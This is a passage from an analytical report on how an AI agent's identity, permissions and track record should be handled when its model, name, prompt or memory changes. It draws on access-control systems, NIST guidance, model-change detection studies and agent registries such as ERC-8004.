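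Qin and colleagues chose to leave memory out of the robot's identity hash, and their results show how much its behavior can change without changing the hash. Their example is a robot that keeps failing to grip glass cups until it tries a force of 25 newtons. The system stores this lesson in a table but computes the hash from a fixed manifest that excludes the table. In a synthetic test, a robot with stored lessons made 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than one without memory, and the hash stayed the same. This suits an auditor who needs a stable certificate, but it makes the hash a poor label for a track record, because two robots that behave very differently can share it. The planner, which decides what the robot does, is also outside the hash, so a company could replace it without changing the certified identity.

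*ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes another hash for robots, designed to survive upgrades. A robot keeps its identity and certificate when an operator upgrades its grasping skill from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. The identity changes if someone adds or removes a skill, or edits the persona, environment or policy files. Under this scheme, Ledger would keep its identity after a new version of its payment skill, but renaming it Quill would create a new identity if its name were in the persona file.

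A hash changes with any edit to the text it covers, no matter how minor. The table applies Kadaboina's rules to Ledger, assuming the harness keeps the notes separate from the system prompt.

| Change | Fingerprint | Likely effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| The company installs a newer model | Changes | Unknown until someone tests it |
| The company edits "You are Ledger" to "You are Quill" in the prompt | Changes | Probably small |
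| The company adds a tool that the agent never uses | Changes | Probably small |
| Someone deletes the note about duplicate invoices | Stays the same | More double payments |
| The provider alters the model but keeps its identifier | Stays the same | Unknown, and nobody knows to test it |

Kadaboina concedes that it is unclear which changes are "material" and suggests that a later version might compare two configurations to separate important changes from trivial ones. He also leaves open whether an agent may finish its current tasks after a change. An immediate block could leave Ledger's twelve waiting invoices unprocessed.

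*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the best defence of leaving memory out. It separates what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. The model, tools and permissions determine which actions are possible. They rarely change, and a person should approve each change. Memories and conversations influence which of those actions the agent takes. They change constantly, so Zhou would log them without requiring approval each time.

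This works well for permissions. Ledger can send $5,000 with or without its notes, so the company doesn't need to reconsider the limit whenever Ledger adds a note. It works less well for a trust level, which is a forecast of what the agent will choose to do. Whether Ledger pays the same invoice twice depends partly on its notes. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) also reports that when a new model takes over its predecessor's sessions, its behaviour shifts towards the predecessor's, which is another reason not to treat inherited text as neutral.

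A company can avoid part of the dilemma by hashing the configuration and the memory file separately and logging both hashes with every payment. A new note would then leave the record intact, and an auditor could still establish which notes Ledger had when it paid a particular bill. Qin and colleagues similarly recommend that each stored lesson point back to the events behind it and that the log show which lessons the planner consulted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) likewise keeps the model's hash and version in a layer separate from the agent's cryptographic identity, so an owner can record a new model without changing that identity.

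Someone still has to decide which changes to the notes call for a new test. Deleting half the file and rewriting a payment rule are obvious candidates. But the size of an edit is a poor guide, because one added line about bank accounts could do more damage than a hundred about delivery addresses.

### Changes the owner can't see

In the cases so far, the owner knew that something had changed. But most owners rent their model from a provider and can't inspect what is running. Ristea and Mavroudis measured how steady a rented model is, using a string that OpenAI returned with each response to identify the system behind it. Over two months in 2026 they collected 69,600 of these strings for six model names, with the same prompt and settings each time. Even the steadiest, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different strings, and the most common one accounted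 for only 18.8% of its responses. The general name GPT-4.1 returned 223 different strings.

A new string may reflect different hardware or serving software rather than a change to the model's weights, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the string means. But the figures are a problem for anyone who takes "exact configuration" literally. If the serving system counts as part of the configuration, Ledger's record could lapse between two invoices on the same afternoon. Otherwise, the owner is trusting the provider to ensure that these differences are harmless.

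An owner can also look for changes in the outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test that starts by assuming the model's parameters haven't changed and uses only the model's answers as evidence. Zhou gives the declared model the recorded inputs again and compares the new outputs with the old. This works only if two answers from the same model are more alike than answers from different models. Zhou checked nine models from seven providers at temperature zero, the least random setting, and scored pairs of answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their characters matched. Pairs from the same model scored 0.538 on average, compared with 0.114 for pairs from different models.

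Scores varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against itself and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169, so a genuine Kimi can look much like a substitute. Single comparisons are unreliable in general. At the best cut-off for this score, the pass rate was only 57 percentage points higher for same-model pairs than for different-model pairs. The method did better against models that Zhou had sabotaged through further training, detecting at least 90% of them in every set-up.

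Testing more prompts rules out smaller rates of divergence. If a substitute would fail on a share *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 1% gives 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) as the largest *p* that remains plausible after a clean run. A model that passes 100 checks could still diverge on up to 4.5% of prompts, and one that passes 200 on up to 2.3%. Not every divergence would be an error, but 2.3% is nearly six times Ledger's overall error rate. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the agent's real work.

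Even honest providers make the outputs harder to interpret. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, lists undocumented choices that change a model's answers, including default system prompts and repetition penalties. A fair test has to allow for a range of legitimate set-ups.

An agent's history complicates the test further. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model that continues another model's conversation begins to write like it. A text classifier detected DeepSeek standing in for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written its side of the whole conversation, but only 72% when it took over halfway through. For Claude Haiku standing in for Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. Tian also tested models by asking them for random numbers and coin flips, using fresh conversations to set the alarm threshold. When the same questions were repeated in long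 conversations, the test falsely reported a model swap in 28% of Sonnet's sessions and all of Gemma-3-27B's.

Tian's remedy is to send the same history to the genuine model several times and check whether the suspect answer stands out from the replies. With four audited turns and 16 reference calls, this caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. Tian tested conversations, not memory files, but the lesson plausibly applies to both, so anyone comparing Quill with a reference copy of its model should probably load the same notes into each.

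Hardware could show more directly what is running. Some processors have a protected area that can sign a report of the software loaded into it, and any change to the model or its settings would alter that report. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that covers the agent's code, models and inputs in this way. Omega stores earlier measurements, so it only has to measure newly added components. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the provider has to take part, and that doing this at commercial scale would need hardware and key management that AI services don't yet have. Until then, the owner of a rented agent is probably better off running a fixed set of test invoices every week and investigating any drop in the score, whatever the cause.

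### The cost of starting again

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Rebuilding the evidence takes far longer than renewing a certificate, especially when errors are rare.

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that Quill's error rate is below Ledger's 0.4%. If Quill makes no errors, it needs 748 invoices, because an agent with a 0.4% error rate would have a 5% chance of a clean run that long (0.996⁷⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). At 20 invoices per working day, that takes more than seven weeks, and an agent exactly as good as Ledger would fail the test 95% of the time. To show only that the rate is below 1%, Quill needs 299 clean invoices, and an agent as good as Ledger would still fail about 70% of the time. The company could allow a few errors, but would then need a larger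 sample. An owner who changed models as often as Meiklejohn would never finish the testing.

Mittal replies that callers can share the work of testing, since one careful attestation can serve many of them, and that in the worst case a caller sets one extra challenge for each new combination of provider and task. One challenge may expose an agent that can't do the job, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the agent fails 4 times in 1,000 or 40. A shared attestation also wouldn't cover Ledger's private notes. The company could learn from it how well the new model checks invoices in general, but not how well it uses the warning about duplicates.

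Replaying old invoices is faster because Quill could work through 748 of them without waiting for suppliers to send more. But Ledger wrote some of the notes in the memory file after making mistakes on those same invoices, so the file may now contain the answers. A fairer test would give Quill the notes as they stood before each invoice arrived, or use only invoices that came in after the notes were last edited.

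The view is more practical if a lapsed record stays on file. If Quill does badly and the company reinstalls the old model, prompt and tools, Ledger's 1,000 invoices become relevant again, as long as the provider still offers that model and the notes haven't changed much. An agent with fallback models, like the one in Docker's example, could have a separate record for each, and Zhou's certificates already list the allowed models. The company might then let the main model pay up to $5,000 and a rarely used substitute only $500. It could also give an old record partial weight, but it would need a way to decide how much.

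Strict expiry also gives an owner with a good record a reason to put off a useful upgrade. An owner with a bad record could escape it without changing the model. If Ledger had made 40 errors instead of 4, the company could edit a line of its prompt and present a configuration with no recorded errors. Preventing this requires keeping the bad record attached to something the edit doesn't change, such as the account through which the company acts.

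## The view that the record belongs to the account and its accountable owner

On this view, an AI agent's record belongs to the account it acts through and, ultimately, to the owner who answers for that account. For example, an agent called Ledger pays suppliers through an account that a company opened for it. If the company edits Ledger's prompt, replaces its model or renames it Quill, the account stays the same and the company still answers for the payments, so a bad record survives the change.

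Most computer systems already attach permissions to accounts. Long before AI agents, companies gave accounts to ordinary programs, and an account normally kept its permissions when someone updated the program behind it.

### How access control ties a permission to an identity

A principal is a person or program that a system can recognise as the source of a request. It presents a credential, such as a password, secret key or certificate. Authentication is the check that the credential is genuine and belongs to that principal. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether to allow the request. Administrators usually define a role, such as "invoice payer", give it permissions and assign principals to it, instead of writing out permissions for each principal. Revocation cancels a credential or permission before it expires.

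Say that Ledger's account is called invoices-01 and has the invoice payer role. A $3,000 payment then goes through in five steps:

1. The model writes a request to use the payment tool, with the supplier and the amount.
2. The harness sends the request to the payment system, along with the credential for invoices-01.
3. The payment system authenticates the credential and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
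4. It looks up the role, finds a limit of $5,000 and authorises the payment.
5. It sends the money and logs the account, the amount and the time.

The model takes part only in step 1. After that, the payment system has a valid credential and an amount below the limit, so a different model that wrote the same request would get the same result. The agent's display name does not affect the result.

### Service accounts, OAuth and SPIFFE

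Invoices-01 is a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. The program often authenticates with a secret key saved in its settings, and the other system checks only that the key is valid. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that keys of this kind "do not prove identity", because any person or program that obtains one can use it. A payment system that checks only the key therefore can't tell Ledger from a thief who has the key, or Ledger's old model from its new one.

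Some people give an agent their own password instead of a service account. The agent's actions are then logged under that person's name, so an auditor may not learn that an agent was involved, let alone which model it was running.

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program some of their access without handing over a password. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list it among the standards they might apply to agents. Suppose the company's finance manager wants Ledger to read the invoices that arrive in her mailbox:

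1. Ledger's harness sends her to the email provider's sign-in page. The request includes the harness's client ID, which is its registered identifier with the provider, and the access it wants, such as permission to read mail.
2. She signs in and approves the request.
3. The provider issues the harness an access token that soon expires, often with a second token that the harness can use to get replacements without asking her again.
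4. The harness attaches the access token to each request for mail. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the request.

None of these checks normally involves the model. The manager may have approved the request in March, when Ledger ran on the old model, and the harness can keep renewing its tokens after an upgrade in June. She would see another approval page only if the harness requested more access, the old approval expired, or someone revoked it.

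NIST recommends some stronger versions of OAuth. One ties each token to a cryptographic key held by the program, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This doesn't prevent a new model from using the token, because the harness keeps its key through the upgrade. Another version replaces broad grants with detailed ones, such as permission to pay one supplier up to a set amount. A company could try to add an approved model version to the details, but the payment system would still need a reliable way to check which model was running.

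SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) comes closest to detecting the change. It gives cryptographic identities to workloads, which are pieces of running software. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, checks a workload against properties that an administrator has registered before issuing the identity. These might include the system account it runs under or the fingerprint of its container image, the package that holds the software and everything it needs to run. If the properties match, the workload receives a short-lived certificate that it can use to authenticate to other systems.

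Whether SPIRE would detect Ledger's upgrade depends on where the model runs and what the administrator registered. If the company keeps the model in the same container image as the harness and has registered the image's fingerprint, a new model produces a new fingerprint. Quill then gets no certificate until an administrator registers the new image. But if Ledger rents its model over the internet, the model can change while the container stays the same, and SPIRE would miss the change. It would also miss the change if the administrator had registered only the system account.

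In the usual set-up, Ledger's $5,000 permission survives both the upgrade and the renaming unless someone adds a check, such as the comparison of approved and running configurations that Nguyen and Husain tested. Any fallback model gets the same limit as the main one. But if the company opens a new account for Quill because the old name looks untidy in the records, Quill starts with no payment permission, even if the model has not changed.

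### The case for holding the owner to account

The company chose the new model, when to install it and whether to test it first. If Quill pays a supplier twice, the bank can close the company's account, and an auditor can ask the finance manager why nobody tested the upgrade. Neither can penalize or question the model. Its provider may have withdrawn it by the time anyone finds the mistake, while the company still has an address, contracts and money.

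Suppliers already deal with human staff on these terms. A supplier that has worked with the same accounts department for ten years doesn't disregard that history when a clerk leaves. It expects the company to hire a competent replacement and correct any mistakes. The new clerk may also have the same payment limit, because the limit is attached to the job.

NIST similarly wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and a link to the user or system that operates it. It considers this especially important for financial transactions and health information, where nobody should be able to deny that they authorised an action.

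The owner's record is arguably also evidence about the next model. A company that tests every upgrade and withdraws the bad ones is more likely to have chosen well this time. But the relevant sample is the company's upgrades, which are far fewer than its invoices. Ledger's 1,000 invoices came from one choice of model, so they show little about how often the company chooses badly. Suppose it has made five upgrades and none caused trouble. Even if 45% of its upgrades were bad, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of five good ones in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes therefore can't rule out a rate almost that high, even assuming that one upgrade is much like another.

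### An answerable owner can still install a bad model

Accountability determines who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't make the new model competent. Suppose Quill's error rate is 4% instead of 0.4%, and the company notices after 30 working days. At 20 invoices a day, Quill will have made about 24 errors, where Ledger would have made two or three. The company can still pay everyone it should have paid, but it may not recover money that Quill sent to a fraudster. Late payment also won't fully repair the harm to a supplier that needed the money to pay its staff that week.

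The company may have to pay for Quill's mistakes, which gives it a reason to test Quill first. That incentive is weaker if the company is unlikely to be caught or has little to lose, and even a careful owner can misjudge a model. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

Defenders of the account view can reply that the company can review the permission at every change. Access control makes this easy, because an administrator can change a role without replacing the account. On the day of the upgrade, the company could cut the limit for invoices-01 from $5,000 to zero, so that a person has to approve every payment. It could then restore the limit in stages as Quill passes its tests. Ledger's and Quill's payments would stay in one log, and the same owner would answer for both.

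I think that reply is right about permissions, but it means the trust level has to come from something other than the account. The review is only useful if the reviewer looks at how the new model performs. The review also has to take place, and nothing in the account shows when one is due, even if the provider quietly changes the model. With automatic fallbacks, the company would have to review every model on the list in advance.

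Frequent reviews may make reviewers careless. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST is concerned with requests that agents make as they work, but a manager who had to approve new models as often as Meiklejohn switched them might well stop reading the requests too. A company could reserve full reviews for new models and changes to payment rules, and only log a renaming.

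### What NIST has asked and proposed

A company might expect official guidance on when such a review is due, but much of NIST's February 2026 concept paper consists of questions for the public. The paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available technology. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether the centre should build one for agent identity.

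They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or vary with the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They propose using existing standards so that access systems can distinguish agents from people and manage what each agent may do, from actions that need human approval to fully autonomous ones.

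On authorisation, Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how it can prove its authority for a specific action. The project would explore OAuth and rule-based access policies, and would link each agent to specific users so that someone remains accountable for delegated work. On audit, they ask how to keep tamper-proof logs of what agents did and intended, and how to trace each action to a human authorisation. They propose linking every action to the identity of the agent that took it.

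They never discuss what should happen when an owner replaces the model or installs a new version. The closest they come is asking whether access policies can update when an agent's "context changes", and their example is an agent that gains new tools and data. If the company let Ledger read payroll files, that would plainly count as a change of context. It is less clear whether a new model with the same tools would count, although it may change how the agent uses all of them.

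The paper's diagram of an agent may partly explain the omission. It shows the agent and the "reasoning model" as separate components that exchange messages, with the agent fetching tools and information for the model. NIST's "agent" is therefore close to the harness, and an identity that belongs to the harness needn't change when the model does. Still, some of the listed standards could help. Next Generation Access Control, a standard for detailed access rules, supports policy updates in response to events. A company could make installing a new model one of those events, so that the limit drops automatically, though the paper doesn't suggest this.

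The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk scheduled for November on what NIST learned from them. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

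NIST also drew on the comments for its August post, which covers five bad habits: sharing credentials, using keys that last too long, granting access too broadly, running agents under a person's local account, and asking people for too many approvals. The post is mostly about stolen credentials, excessive access and actions that nobody can trace to the right party, and it doesn't discuss replacing the model either. Its advice to use short-lived credentials could help indirectly, because each renewal is a chance to check what is running. But a harness usually renews its credentials automatically, so someone would have to build that check.

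Spruce Systems (2026), one of the vendors that commented, would go further in separating identity from the model. It proposes assigning the agent's identity, means of authentication and capabilities to the environment where the agent runs, much as a computer allocates storage to a program. Under that design, if the company installed a new model in Ledger's environment, the bank access would already be in place.

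Respondents to a separate NIST request for information on securing agents also concentrated on credentials. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Twilio and others wanted agents to have unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. The digest describes a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Fast revocation would limit the damage from Quill's mistakes only after someone noticed them.

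In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect access tokens from attackers. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in NIST's series on agent identity. According to the August post, the next one was to cover principles for durable agent design.

### Entra Agent ID as a worked example

Microsoft already sells much of what NIST describes. Entra is its system for managing accounts and access, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Microsoft calls an agent's account an "agent identity". Companies create these accounts from a blueprint, a template that can serve many agents. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so when an agent needs access to something, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to request a token.

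Microsoft also divides responsibility for an agent between people. Its *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* uses "owner" for the technical administrator who manages an agent's configuration and operation. The "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews, which is closer to what "owner" has meant so far in this report. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity, while technical owners are optional.

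The table applies these parts to Ledger, assuming that the company keeps the same agent identity after the upgrade.

| Part of Entra | What it does | What happens when Ledger becomes Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Holds the credentials and passes its OAuth permissions to every agent identity made from it | The new model works with the same credentials and permissions |
| Object ID | Identifies the account within the company's part of Entra | Stays the same |
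| Display name | Appears in Teams, Outlook and the administrators' screens | An administrator changes it to Quill |
| Sponsor | Answers for the agent | The same person or group still answers |
| Technical owner | Manages the configuration | May be the person who installs the new model |

The $5,000 figure would probably be in the payment software, which would rely on Entra to authenticate the account. An agent can also receive access directly through what Microsoft calls an access package, which the agent, its sponsor or its technical owner can request. Replacing the model doesn't require a new request.

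The sponsor can carry out the review that defenders of the account view have in mind. But the technical owner can be someone else, so an engineer could install the new model while the sponsor went on answering for Ledger without knowing that it had changed. Entra's lifecycle policies can also require someone to reconfirm an agent identity periodically. If the company set the period at a year and upgraded the model a week after the last confirmation, Quill could work for 51 weeks before the next one. A simple remedy is to require the sponsor's approval before anyone changes a payment agent's model.

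An auditor could fairly easily connect Quill with Ledger in Entra's logs, because the object ID doesn't change with the name. But Microsoft says the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in its services, don't currently separate agents from other identities. Requests from an agent identity appear as requests from an application, and some agents also have user accounts, whose requests appear as those of users. To find out which requests came from agents, the auditor has to match the entries with Entra's sign-in logs. To find the model version, the auditor would need the harness's own log.

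Microsoft advises companies to give each agent instance its own identity, so that they can trace its actions and disable it without affecting the others. A company following this advice could treat the upgraded Quill as the same instance, which would keep its permissions and log entries together. If the company instead treated Quill as a new instance, it would create a new identity and review what access to grant. Quill's history would then be split between two IDs, and the company would need to record the link between them.

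Ledger's suppliers can't see any of this. The object ID is unique only within the company's part of Entra, and the sponsor's name is in the company's own records. Booth and colleagues likewise limit their first project to agents inside an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A supplier who gets an email from Quill sees a new name and perhaps a familiar address. To find out whether this is the agent that agreed to a ten-day payment term in March, the supplier has to ask the company or look up an identifier that both sides can check.

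## The view that the record belongs to a registered identifier

On this view, a registry gives the company's invoice agent, Ledger, a number, say 4127, that it never assigns to another agent. The registry lists the agent's name, model, owner and contact address under that number, and the owner can update any of them. The record belongs to the number. Quill still has that number after the upgrade, so the record is Quill's, and suppliers can look it up themselves.

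Company registration already works this way. In many countries a company keeps its registration number when it changes its name, directors or address, so a creditor with an old invoice can still find out whom to pursue.

### Renaming and replacing the model

Suppose the company changes only the agent's name, from Ledger to Quill, and keeps the model, notes and tools. A supplier that relies on names may then treat Quill as a stranger, although the two have dealt with each other for a year. If the company later gives the name Ledger to a new payroll agent, the supplier may also trust that agent because of invoices Quill handled. A registered number prevents both mistakes, as long as Quill's messages include it and the supplier's software checks it.

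The registry should also keep old names with their dates, so that an auditor who searches for "Quill" next year and one who has an old email signed "Ledger" will reach the same entry. The audit history, the $5,000 limit and the expected error rate can stay as they were, because nothing that produced them has changed. Even if the name also appears in the agent's prompt, changing it there probably has little effect on the agent's work. The edit would change a hash of the prompt but not the registry's number.

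The company can record a new model as easily as a new label, by updating a field in the registry. The two updates look alike there, but only the new model changes the part of the agent that reads the invoices. The registered identifier shows which agent made 4 errors in 1,000 invoices, but it is no reason to expect the same error rate from a different model.

A registry could still make the forecast easier. If it recorded the date of each model change and filed every result under both the registered number and the model version, a supplier would see 1,000 invoices under the old model and none under the new one. Someone would then have to decide how much those 1,000 invoices should count toward the forecast.

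### IDs for instances and systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed scheme of this kind. Each ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes, which can be anything that helps someone decide how to deal with the AI, such as test results, past incidents, the system prompt, the external memory, or links to other AIs it created.

The identifier refers to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session, with one initial user and one history of interaction. Chan and colleagues chose a small unit because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. One user may have given unusual instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of the sessions. For companies that run AI for others, they propose a simple version of the identifier with two parts, one for the instance and one for the "system", which is the model together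 with the software that runs it.

They also list several levels at which a registry could file incidents. The last column applies each level to Quill.

| Level | Incidents on file | What a supplier could learn about Quill |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Those in a single session | Whether this session has already gone wrong |
| Instances with a shared property | For example, those with harmful instructions in their prompts | How other agents with similar payment rules have done |
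| One user | Those involving one user | Whether the company's other agents have caused trouble |
| One kind of party | For example, those between GPT-4 and hospitals | How the new model has dealt with suppliers elsewhere |
| One system | Those of one version, such as GPT-4 as of 9 April 2024 | What anyone has reported about the new model |
| Several versions | Those of every version of GPT-4 | Which problems have lasted through upgrades |

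This removes part of the difficulty, because an incident can belong to more than one unit. If Quill pays a supplier twice, the registry can file the mistake under the session, the company and the model, which improves the audit history. Setting the trust level is harder, because the company may have an excellent history while the new model has a poor one.

Chan and colleagues compare their IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its incidents and maintenance and can also lead to separate records for its systems and subsystems. A plane keeps its tail number when mechanics replace an engine, and the new engine has its own serial number and service history. Similarly, Quill would keep number 4127, and the new model would have a record built up with other users. The analogy is weaker on safety, because aviation authorities approve which types of engine may go on which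 aircraft, but nobody has approved this model to work from Ledger's notes.

### Branches, merges and ancestor links

Software can also split and combine in ways a plane can't. Chan and colleagues call a split a "branch", which can happen when a chatbot regenerates an answer and the user continues from both versions. The two conversations share a past, but what happens in one no longer affects the other, so each gets a new ID with a link to their common ancestor.

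In a "merge", two instances contribute to a new one. The paper's example is software that draws on two users' sessions to stage a debate. The merged instance gets its own ID because both users can continue their original sessions, and it links back to the two original instances.

The links matter because copying a context can also copy a problem. If an instance misbehaved before someone copied its inputs into another, the second instance's user would want to know. Incidents in one branch after the split may even be informative about the other. Chan and colleagues leave open how far a registry should follow these links, partly because an ancestor's history may contain another user's private information.

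Under this scheme, a contractor who copied Ledger's folder would have a separate instance linked to Ledger. A supplier could see the shared past without mistaking one agent for the other. But someone has to record the link. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can paste an old instance's inputs into a new one by hand, and the company running the AI may not notice. Detecting this could require comparing users' inputs for similarities, which the researchers consider invasive and perhaps suitable only when the stakes are high.

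The contractor could also put Ledger's ID on the copy's messages. Chan and colleagues call this "instance spoofing" and suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each output, so that a recipient can check where the output came from. They recommend only limited trials, starting with uses such as financial transactions, and want services to keep admitting AIs without IDs.

### A memory file in a new model

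Two of Chan and colleagues' suggestions bear on Ledger's upgrade, and they support different conclusions. If a company saves an instance's history and reloads it later, the instance should tentatively keep its ID, because its past incidents and context help to explain its behaviour. But if the underlying model changes, the system's ID should change too, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. A fine-tuned system also gets a new system ID, with a link to the original.

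Neither suggestion covers a notes file that a new model reads, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. The system part of Quill's identifier would have to change. The instance part could arguably stay, if loading the notes counts as reloading Ledger. But Quill receives only what Ledger wrote down, not the full history of interaction, and Chan and colleagues treat an instance as beginning when someone loads a system for a user. A new instance with an ancestor link therefore fits better. Ledger's mistakes would remain easy to find, but they would be recorded as those of Quill's predecessor.

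The same reasoning causes trouble even before the upgrade. If Ledger's harness opened a fresh context window every working day, a year's work would amount to about 250 instances joined by a notes file. Neither part of the identifier would refer to what the suppliers call Ledger. A long-lived agent's identifier seems to need a third part that stays the same across sessions and models. Chan and colleagues come close to this when they suggest linking instances to their own incident databases if future systems persist for longer.

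They also say that ancestor links make the boundary of an instance less important, since a reader can reach the same information wherever the boundary falls. This holds for an investigator who follows the links, but less so for a supplier whose software reads a single score, because whoever calculates that score has to either count Ledger's record as Quill's or leave it out.

### ERC-8004

A public system that attaches scores to agents' numbers already exists. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and assess each other without an existing relationship. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain together and where programs called smart contracts can store data. The system went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and also runs on other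 blockchains, including Base and BNB Smart Chain.

Ethereum's specification describes three registries:

- **Identity.** The registry gives each agent the next available number, in the form of a token that its owner holds. The token points to a registration file, which contains the agent's name, description and contact points.
- **Reputation.** Clients submit feedback under the agent's number. Anyone can read the entries or ask for an average, with the option of counting only certain clients or certain tags.
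- **Validation.** An agent's owner can ask an independent party to check a piece of work, for example by running it again. The result also goes under the agent's number.

Suppose the company registers Ledger as number 4127 and later renames it. The company changes one field in the registration file, and the feedback stays with number 4127. Whether the old name survives depends on where the file is stored. If it is at an ordinary web address, the company can edit it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of agents on BNB Smart Chain embed the file's contents in the pointer itself. Changing the name then means changing the pointer, and the blockchain keeps the earlier one.

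The company doesn't have to update anything when it replaces the model. The file has no standard field for the model. An owner can add one, but a client that requests Quill's average will still get Ledger's feedback mixed in. Suppose Ledger has 200 ratings that average 99 out of 100, and the first 20 ratings after the upgrade average 80. The combined average is 97.3, which hides most of the drop.

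The feedback tags could partly solve this problem. If every client tagged its rating with the model version, another client could request the average for the new model alone. But suppliers usually don't know which model they dealt with, and the specification leaves the wording of tags to developers. A client that knew the date of the upgrade could instead separate the ratings by date, since the blockchain shows when each one arrived.

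### The missing model

An AI developer raised this gap in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, noting that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model, although agents can behave very differently depending on the model. The developer asked whether there was any way to ensure consistent behaviour. Someone who appears to be one of the proposal's authors replied that services that depend on a particular model should use a form of validation that can verify it, and that "[o]therwise it is fine to simply rely on reputation."

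The first half of the reply is reasonable, because a supplier that cares which model checks its invoices could insist on an attestation. But Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026, so owners had no standard place to publish an attestation. A later post in the *ERC-8004* discussion says the standard provides no way to verify that a running agent matches its declared description. If the company wrote the new model's name in Quill's file, suppliers would have to trust that the name was correct.

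The second half assumes that ratings still describe the agent after its model changes, which the developer had questioned. If they don't, reputation is not a good substitute for knowing the model. New ratings would eventually reveal a bad upgrade, but only after it had harmed some clients, and a long record of good ratings would slow the fall in the average.

### How people use the registries

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks as of 3 August 2026, along with 527,270 items of feedback. Its figures for the three largest networks differ from those Xiong and colleagues collected in May.

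| Network | Identities, 13 May (Xiong) | Identities, 3 August (Jin) | Feedback, 13 May (Xiong) | Feedback, 3 August (Jin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 | 29,444 | 11,705 |
| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 | 122,798 | 418,959 |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 | 3,058 | 3,209 |

Some of the August counts are lower than the May ones, even though the records are supposed to be permanent. The most likely reason is that the two teams used different methods. Xiong and colleagues reconstructed their totals from blockchain events, whereas Jin and colleagues took theirs from a public registry service. The totals are therefore approximate, but both teams found many registrations and a very uneven spread of feedback. In August, Base had about a tenth of the identities and nearly four-fifths of the feedback.

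Few of the registered agents seem to be working. In May, 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file.

The feedback is also a poor record of conduct. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of it on each network came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The deployed contract rejects ratings from the accounts of the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. On Base, submitting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent. The researchers flagged 90.6% of reviewers there as probably coordinated because their accounts were first funded from a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, but when the researchers removed those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of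 the rated agents on Base had none left.

These failures come from the feedback, not the identifiers. An identifier can keep a record in one place through any number of changes, but the record may be worthless. Ledger's 1,000 invoices are better evidence because the company can check each one against a payment and any complaint from the supplier.

The number isn't fully portable either. An agent that registers on three networks gets three numbers and three separate sets of ratings. Its registration file can list all three numbers, but the owner writes that list and the registry doesn't verify it. One forum participant suggested calculating the number from the agent's web domain and account address, so that it would be the same on every network. But a change of domain would then produce a new number, and a registry is supposed to prevent that sort of break.

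### Selling a number

ERC-8004 lets an owner transfer the token, and the feedback goes with it. Suppose the company sells number 4127 to a stranger but keeps its model, notes and staff. The buyer can connect a different agent, and clients will still see Ledger's ratings. The deployed contract clears the address to which clients send payments when the token is transferred, but it does not reset the ratings.

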